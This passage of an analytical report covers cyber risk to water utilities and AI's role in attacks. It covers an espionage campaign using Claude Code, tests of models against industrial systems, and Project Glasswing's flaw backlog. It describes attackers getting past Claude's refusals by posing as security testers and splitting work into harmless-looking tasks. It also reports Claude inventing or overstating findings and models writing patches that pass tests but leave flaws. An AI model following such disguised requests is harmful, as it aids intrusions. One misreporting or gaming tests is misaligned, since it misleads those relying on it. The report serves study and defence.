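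The law does little to correct this. The EPA can require utilities to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and can order them to fix critical flaws in an emergency, but it has no clear authority to set general cybersecurity standards. The duty to assess risks applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which exempts about nine in ten systems.

In March 2023, the EPA tried to close the gap by reinterpreting an existing rule. States already inspect water systems every few years in sanitary surveys, which cover wells, tanks, pumps and treatment. In a memo, the EPA told them to check the security of the control equipment too. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memo in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the memo that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. CyberAv3ngers began its attacks on American water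 controllers the following month.

### Do 80% of systems lack basic security?

Kramer and colleagues write that about 80% of American water systems "lack even basic cyber hygiene". They cite a press release from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto promoting two bills, one of them on cybersecurity for rural water systems. This is weak evidence for a national rate. To rely on the figure, a reader would need to know who produced it, which systems they examined and what they counted as basic cyber hygiene.

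The nearest official comparison is from the EPA. Fortune (2024) reported that about 70% of the utilities federal officials had inspected over the previous year violated standards meant to prevent intrusions. This is close to 80% but measures something else, because the inspectors were enforcing the legal duty to assess risks and plan for emergencies. A utility could fail because of an incomplete document, though others had more alarming failures, such as never changing default passwords. The inspections covered only utilities above the 3,300 threshold, and nothing suggests that officials chose them at random.

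If the 80% is right, 40,000 of the 50,000 systems would have poor hygiene, but most Americans could still get their water from a protected utility. The figure would hold even if every large and medium-sized system were well protected, as long as 89% of the small ones were not. Some systems with poor hygiene may also be unexposed. A village pump that runs on a timer and has no network connection might fail every item on a checklist, yet no hacker could reach it. CISA counted a little over 100 exposed systems that attackers targeted in July, a tiny fraction of 40,000, though others may be exposed but not yet attacked.

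Weak security seems common, especially among small utilities. The most important information for policy would be how many controllers can be reached from the internet and what each one operates, but the 80% figure doesn't include either.

### What would help

CISA, the FBI and the EPA tell utilities to take controllers off the open internet. If staff still need remote access, they should connect through a secure gateway that checks who they are. These steps would probably have stopped most of the July lockouts, since the attackers depended on reaching the controllers directly. According to ThreatRoundup, Siemens worked with Unit 42, found no previously unknown vulnerabilities in its products, and attributed the problem to how they were exposed and configured.

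The alerts also mention an even simpler protection for controllers that have a physical key switch, which is to leave the switch in the "run" position to block remote changes to the program. Both measures add work, since a utility that gives up remote control may have to send someone to each pump station every day. The FBI and EPA also want utilities to practise running their plants by hand and to keep clean backups, which would shorten an outage after a successful attack.

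For utilities that can't do the work themselves, the federal government and Texas have set up a pilot called Project Watershed 250, in which private security companies look for vulnerabilities in Texan water systems and help fix them for free. This helps utilities below the poverty line because skilled people do the work instead of sending instructions. But the pilot covers only one state, and a contractor could make a system vulnerable again by installing a new modem after the companies leave. Kramer and colleagues call such efforts well intentioned but think they don't address the underlying causes.

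Volunteers offer similar help. DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the hacker conference DEF CON, pairs security specialists with small utilities and began with only a handful of utilities. If each small system needed two days of a specialist's time a year, 45,000 systems would need 90,000 days, or the full-time work of about 400 people. That is possible, but it is a lot of time to ask volunteers to donate every year, and each utility has to trust a stranger with access to its controls.

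Equipment makers and contractors may be able to reach more utilities with less effort. Rockwell has published instructions for regaining access to a locked controller. A contractor who set up systems in 50 towns in the same unsafe way made an attacker's work easier, but can also correct all 50 with one design. Somebody still has to pay for the visits to each town, and existing contracts may not specify who.

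Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would set mandatory, tiered cybersecurity standards and provide $600 million a year for the sector. Kramer and colleagues want a similar approach, with stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones and federal support for both.

### What $600 million a year would buy

Spread evenly over 50,000 systems, the money comes to $12,000 each. Assuming an experienced security specialist costs $150,000 a year with benefits, that pays for about one month of the specialist's time.

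This could be enough for basic defence. If a small utility has three remote pump stations, and a secure gateway costs $2,000 per station to buy and run for the first year, $6,000 would be left. That would pay a contractor for 40 hours at $150 an hour to find forgotten modems, set passwords and make backups. In later years the equipment would cost less, so more of the money could go towards checking. The money would not pay for round-the-clock monitoring or for replacing old controllers across a whole plant.

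An even split is probably not the best one, and the alternatives give very different results:

- If only one system in ten has an exposed controller, giving the money to those 5,000 would provide $120,000 each.
- A split by population would come to less than $2 per American, so a village of 500 people would get about $900, which would hardly cover a contractor's visit.
- Spread over all 152,000 public water systems, the money would come to about $4,000 each.

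Money would probably be best spent on first finding the exposed controllers and then paying for shared specialists to deal with them, starting where a failure would affect the most people. This depends on a count of the exposed controllers, which nobody has published.

This case supports claim 5 better than the earlier ones. Change Healthcare could easily afford the control it lacked, and more money might not have helped, but many small water utilities can't afford the controls they need. They also have the same problem as the clinic in the model of loss, because households bear much of the harm from a boil-water notice and can't switch to another supplier. Mayuresh Dani, of the security company Qualys, told Sabin that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources had left communities more exposed. Still, the reported damage in July was modest, and a utility's need for money doesn't show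 that the money should come from an AI safety budget.

### The argument over mandates

The utilities that fought the 2023 memo objected on legal grounds that the EPA had created a new obligation by reinterpreting an old rule, without the usual public consultation. They also doubted that state inspectors who know about wells and chlorine could judge the security of a control network. They said small systems would have to pass the cost on to customers, in places where a few hundred households share the bill. They also worried that a written survey of a utility's weaknesses might become a public record that an attacker could read.

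The Klobuchar-Schiff bill would resolve the legal objection, since Congress can give the EPA authority that a memo cannot. Funding would cover part of the cost, and tiers would let a village meet a simpler standard than a city. Money alone would not produce qualified inspectors, and the survey results would need protection from disclosure. The American Water Works Association, one of the two groups that joined the lawsuit, has backed a model borrowed from the electricity industry, in which utility experts draft standards and a federal regulator approves them. This would probably produce more workable rules, though utilities would have a reason to keep their own obligations light.

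Voluntary advice has a poor record. After the 2023 attacks, federal agencies told utilities to change default passwords and take controllers off the internet, and in 2026 they had to repeat the advice. The 70% figure is also a problem for supporters of mandates, because most of the inspected utilities had not met a legal duty they already had. A standard is unlikely to do much for a small utility unless somebody also helps it comply, which is a reason to keep the bill's rules and its funding together. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

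## What AI adds to an intruder: one espionage campaign and the tests on industrial systems

No public evidence shows that AI did the damage in the refrigeration, Change Healthcare or water cases. But in one well-known espionage campaign, an AI model reportedly did most of the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to spy on companies and governments. The company published its account that November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025).

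### How the group used Claude

The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

A person chose the target of each operation. The group's own software then split the attack into small technical jobs, such as mapping a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless alone, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. At a few points the operators approved the next stage, for example before Claude used a flaw to break in or took data out. In one case, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes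 reviewing its work.

If Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, people did only a tenth to a fifth of it, so each hour of human effort accomplished five to ten times as much, not counting the time the group spent building its software. In the model of loss, this gain appears mainly as more attempts. Its effect on the chance of success is unknown. If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven, but it might have done as well with human hackers and more time.

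Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nearly all the hacking tools were open-source programs that security testers use, and the group's own code mostly connected them to Claude. This fits claim 3, that AI mostly makes known kinds of attack cheaper.

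### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers soon questioned the account. A threat report usually lists the attackers' server addresses and the signatures of their files, so that other organisations can search their own logs. Anthropic published none of this, and outsiders could not confirm the intrusions, the link to China or the 80 to 90% figure. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-weight models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first said Claude made thousands of requests per second and now says it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

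The report partly addresses some of these doubts. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so other people may have seen the technical evidence. Ordinary tools also leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware, though server addresses would still have been useful. The role-play and the splitting of tasks partly explain how the attackers got past Claude's refusals. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably not have mentioned the invented passwords.

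None of this verifies Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The estimate measures share of effort and doesn't weight tasks by difficulty or importance. Choosing a valuable target may take a person ten minutes and matter more than hours of scanning. It is reasonable to accept that the campaign happened and that Claude did a large part of it, but the exact share is uncertain.

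### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Later reports from other organisations make the general picture more credible. In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos described an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which the attackers had used Claude. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, but it picked out a server used to monitor and control machinery and recommended it as a priority target. An attacker with no experience of waterworks might have overlooked that server. Claude then tried two rounds of likely passwords, but a password it couldn't guess was enough to stop it, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruders had breached the operational technology.

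By autumn, attackers no longer had to build their own software for this. Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes the software as "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools and move from one step to the next. Developers built them for red teams, the specialists an organisation hires to test its defences by attacking it. Criminals can combine the frameworks with cheap open-weight models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

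The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people. But they exploit no new weaknesses, and nearly everything the agency has seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". They are also noisy, so defenders who are looking can detect them easily, although the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier.

American agencies gave similar warnings. CISA published a guide to defending against AI hacking frameworks after incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure organisations, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026). These tools look for known flaws and weak configurations. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) reports that the FBI has seen campaigns since at least October in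 which software automated the steps from reconnaissance to data theft, but people still directed it. Anthropic described the same division of labour a year earlier.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks, because some gangs may have replaced their old tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, officials had seen a surge in newly found vulnerabilities but not yet a matching rise in exploitation. The agency expected that rise within months.

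### Ten models plan attacks on industrial systems

Most of these incidents involved office networks and stolen data. Researchers have had to rely mainly on tests to find out what AI could do against pumps and power lines. Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, ran the largest recent one. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten AI models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

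| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three that the researchers considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had 252, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for gaps this large. But some low scores may reflect safeguards rather than a lack of ability, because a model that refuses to help fails the test just like one that doesn't know how. Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same ones. The firm also has a commercial interest in alarming results. On the other hand, its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the software guiding the models was fairly simple and that better software could have raised their scores.

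The open-weight model's 36.2% may matter more than the 90%, because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can suspend a customer who misuses its model. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if the attempts are independent, three of them have about a 74% chance of producing at least one good plan. The attacker must still recognise which plan is good, though, and a novice who could do that reliably would need less help.

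Frenos tested the models' plans but did not have them carried out. The consultancy Booz Allen, which also sells security services, tested AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They reached the industrial control network from a compromised system at the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes, and they also moved physical equipment. This is a much stronger result than a written plan, but moving a machine in a laboratory is easier than damaging one that has operators and safety devices around it.

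### Adapting an exploit for one controller

A test in September 2026 had a more mixed result. Researchers at the security company Forescout already had a working exploit for one model of programmable logic controller. They asked Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar model, and gave it that model's firmware and a real device to practise on. The exploit would let an intruder run their own code on the controller without logging in.

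Claude reached the flaw and crashed the device, but it struggled to take control. It spent much of its time on false leads, and the researchers had to point it to the right part of the program and help it interpret the code. They switched to a stronger version of Claude partway through. The final stage took 8.5 hours of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two harmless demonstrations in which the controller sent messages to another computer.

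The researchers then asked Claude for a program that would let them keep controlling the device remotely. One of Claude's attempts wrote to the wrong part of the memory and permanently destroyed the controller.

The bill for the model leaves out 8.5 hours of a specialist's attention, which would cost about $1,280 at $150 an hour. That specialist also had to understand the controller already. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, so the uplift for this task may have been zero or negative. But the researchers used versions of Claude from early in the year, and they expect newer models to need less help. They also note that once somebody has solved the hard part for one device, changing what the exploit does is quick.

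As in the refrigeration and water cases, the owner's first defence is to keep the controller off the open internet. Turning off the one service this exploit uses would also stop it.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured progress more systematically using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that people or AI systems can attack safely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The paper finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model may use during the attack adds roughly the same amount of progress. An attacker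 can therefore gain some extra success by paying for more computing power, without becoming more skilled.

No model completed either range until Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did so in spring 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives its scores. On 1 December, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research and, despite its name, contains no power plant. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

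| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault stopped what would have been GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about five hours. Twelve successes out of twelve are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The industrial result of three out of ten is much less precise, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to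 65%.

The way the models solved Zero Energy is more worrying than their score. Given a goal but no instructions for reaching it, they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Their success counts against claim 4, that existing defences would stop much of the harm, because this network was much better defended than most hospitals or water utilities. The attack was also more like AI discovery of software flaws than like trying default passwords.

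*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The most important caveat for basic defence is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they can reach those services, but is weaker evidence about whether they could have reached them without the router mistake.

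The low cost also matters. If active defenders stopped 99 out of 100 attempts of this kind, at $168 each, an attacker would spend about $16,800 for each success, far less than the $22 million ransom that UnitedHealth paid. This estimate overstates the attacker's chances if all the attempts are against one organisation, since defenders who catch the first few will look for the rest. It is more realistic for a gang that spreads its attempts over 100 companies and doesn't care which one pays.

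The NCSC, which had helped AISI with the design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). A week earlier, the agency had said that best practice would prevent nearly everything it was seeing. The two statements are consistent, because the earlier one describes the attacks of the past few months and the later one describes a capability that criminals may not have yet. How soon they acquire it depends partly on open-weight models. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that these were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability. The gap had shrunk by early 2026, but AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the larger jumps made since.

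### From a plan to physical damage

A 90% success rate at planning can turn into a much lower rate of successful attacks. Suppose a good plan has six steps and the attacker has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of carrying out each one. The chance of both having a good plan and completing it is 0.9 × 0.8⁶, or about 24%. An AI agent can improve on this by revising the plan when a step fails. In a real network, though, each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice, and AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

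Even an intruder who completes every step may do no physical damage. A controller stores settings such as valve positions and pump speeds, and the intruder has to know which changes would cause harm in that particular plant. Relief valves and other mechanical protections may prevent the worst damage, and an operator may switch to manual control. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this point using a Kaspersky review of about 40 industrial incidents in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing and ransomware. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended on how well the attacker understood it. One intruder knew enough about an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system to destroy the compressors by changing valve settings, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

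AI could supply this missing knowledge. The Mexican case suggests that a model can already recognise industrial equipment and look up its documentation. But a controller's manual doesn't show how a particular waterworks has connected it to its pumps, so the attacker would also need drawings of the site or time to observe the readings. Thomas thinks AI would be good at watching them for long periods once it was inside, since it doesn't need to sleep.

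Some sabotage requires little understanding. The attackers in France used an ordinary defrost function, and those who hit the American water systems mainly changed addresses and passwords. An AI's mistakes may not protect the victim either. Destroying the controller was a failure for Forescout's researchers, who wanted to keep using it, but a saboteur might have wanted that result. Sabin adds that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service.

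So far, the record does not show AI causing a wave of physical damage. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 publicly recorded attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count misses attacks that victims kept quiet about and ends before the water and refrigeration attacks of 2026. Even so, the lower count is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models of 2025 had already made such attacks easy.

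### What a human comparison group adds

None of these tests measures AI uplift, because none of them compares the results with what people could do without AI. In its simplest form, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The AI's score of 90% in the Frenos test doesn't measure how much it would help an intruder, because that depends on how often the intruder could produce good plans without it. If experienced engineers also managed 90%, AI would add little to their chance of success, though it might save them days of work. If novices managed 2%, AI would give them a very large advantage, provided they could carry out the plans.

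RAND, an American research institute, ran an experiment of this kind for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people, from novices to the technically trained, to attempt hacking challenges with or without AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

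The differences between participants with and without AI were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the novices' success rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These gains were not statistically significant either.

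This does not show that the uplift was zero. If each group had about 40 novices and roughly half of them succeeded, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 22 percentage points, so a real effect of 18 points could go undetected. The novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. If they are right, the main danger from such users is that there will be more attackers, as Murray and colleagues' model also suggested.

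Safeguards reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The models were also from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had to do much of the work themselves. In AISI's latest test, the model worked alone for hours with its safeguards off. A person who only has to choose a target and start such a model may get far more help than RAND measured.

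A better trial would give the same simulated plant to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI agents working alone. It would include defenders who respond to alarms, and record the cost of each success as well as the success rate. The results would also need to be published quickly. RAND's participants finished in January, but the results only came out on 28 May, the month after AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones by itself.

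## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: finding software flaws faster than they are fixed

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed both of AISI's ranges in spring 2026, is also very good at finding vulnerabilities. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access first to organisations that write or protect important software, so that they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools. By November, Claude models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629.

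### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

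In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. Anthropic sought organisations where a major attack would have wide effects, and at most partners one could affect more than 100 million people. A small local water utility would not meet that standard, but it could still benefit, because many of the new partners supply software to other organisations, and a fix to a supplier's product protects every customer who installs it.

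Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that by October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals to create three tiers of access. Anthropic has also limited later versions of Mythos to vetted organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that US export controls made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable.

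The restriction may have given defenders less of a head start than it seemed. In May, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security) that AISI had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, comparable in ability to Mythos. The company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier also suspected that Anthropic had limited access because Mythos was very expensive to run, and then presented the limit as a virtue. If attackers could already find many of the same flaws, the benefit of Glasswing depended on how quickly defenders fixed them.

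### What Mythos found

The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within about a month, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can check few of these numbers, because companies often fix flaws in their own products without announcing each one.

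Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos built an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could have run a fake banking site that looked genuine to the customer's device. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer that uses the library still has to add the corrected version to its products, and owners then have to install the update.

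### Where a flaw waits

The open-source scan is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws from discovery to patch. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
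| Patched | 629 |

Checking the candidates causes the first delay. Six security firms reproduce each one, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, but this includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Anthropic had passed on 1,862 reports through this process. It says many confirmed flaws have not reached maintainers because nobody has had time to report them.

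A flaw waiting in a queue can still be dangerous, because other people may find it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had probably found these flaws independently, and an attacker could have too.

Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. In October it also launched a free scanner that projects can sign up for, having conceded in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was short of people to validate findings. Reports no longer have to wait for that validation, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, now have to do the checking, which adds to their backlog.

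Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, got 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Claude's severity ratings do little to help maintainers decide which reports to read first. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that severe.

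The next delay is in writing the patch. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only flaws that already had patches, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports. Under the usual industry rule, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

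AI can also write patches, but less reliably than it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches passed. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying error. Newer models may do better, but someone who knows the program will still have to check a patch before millions of people install it.

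### Is the repair rate 4% or 12%?

The best-known criticism of Glasswing is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. Using the statuses in Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck found that 217 of the 5,083 flaws reported to maintainers, or about 4%, were marked as fixed.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a rate three times as high, since 629 out of 5,087 is about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger, so the dashboard is the better guide to how many patches exist. VulnCheck's figure of just 15 more fixes since September is correct for the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly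 the same period.

Even 12% may be too low, because some of the unchecked reports describe flaws that don't exist and will never need a patch. If half of the 3,225 unchecked reports were wrong, the rate would be about 18%.

The trend is more worrying than the rate. A copy of the dashboard's text in Openwall (2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. Over the next 23 weeks, the total number of reports rose by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Even if the reports stopped today, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it at that pace.

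VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it could trace to Anthropic. But exploitation would also be rare if defenders had used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers found them. And the 442 don't include the thousands of flaws whose details are still secret.

These figures are relevant to claim 5, that basic defences are short of money and effort. Here, too few people are available to check reports and write patches. Anthropic initially committed 25 times as much money to use of the model as to open-source security organisations. Companies repairing their own code have gone much faster. They used a Claude security tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic says is largely because they don't have to coordinate with volunteers. Extra money would probably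 achieve more if it went to maintainers than if it went to more scans.

### How a patch can help an attacker

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, find the lines that changed, and work out what the old version did wrong. If the new code checks the length of a message, for instance, the old code probably failed on messages that were too long. The attacker can then write an exploit that works on copies that haven't been updated. Security specialists call such a flaw an n-day, in contrast to a zero-day. In open-source software, anyone can read the changes directly, so keeping the explanation secret for 45 days hides only part of the information.

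This comparison used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn known vulnerabilities into a complete exploit within hours, and it produced eight different exploits for well under $20,000 (Healey, 2026, *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*). Criminals may already be doing something similar. Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploit code than to look for new flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

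The danger to an organisation depends on whether it installs a patch before attackers have a working exploit. If attackers have one two days after the patch comes out, an organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch, the median that Verizon found, is exposed for 41 days. One that takes 14 days is exposed for 12. If the exploit took 80 days, both would have installed the patch in time. Faster exploits can therefore harm an organisation even if it updates as quickly as before.

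Attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck data in which the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that 88% of attacks on flaws with a public demonstration exploit began within 48 hours of the exploit's release.

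A case from November shows how quickly attackers can exploit published flaws in software that clinics use. OpenEMR is free software for managing patient records, used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in it and set up decoy servers in seven countries to watch for attacks. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, in which intruders stole database passwords and installed programs that would let them return. All of the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers can search the whole internet for old versions of the software. These attackers may not have used AI.

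### What a doubled count means

CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, is growing quickly. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 in another count that Cornelißen cites. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Glasswing accounts for about 0.5% of the year's total, so most of these people used other tools or worked outside Anthropic's programme.

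Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws. VulnCheck says this share has stayed steady, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the 2025 flaws and about 1,400 of the 2026 ones, close to the 1,363 that VulnCheck lists for this year.

Other evidence makes the doubling less certain. In August, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing from year to year. Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for growth in exploitation as almost 100%.

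The percentage is also questionable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately does not calculate it. One reason is that the total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which has nothing to do with how dangerous software is. Another is that catalogues date an exploited flaw from when they listed it, so a flaw from 2019 can be counted among the exploited flaws of 2026. The delay before exploitation, however, biases the percentage downwards. If the median delay is 80 days, attackers have yet to exploit many of the flaws published since late August.

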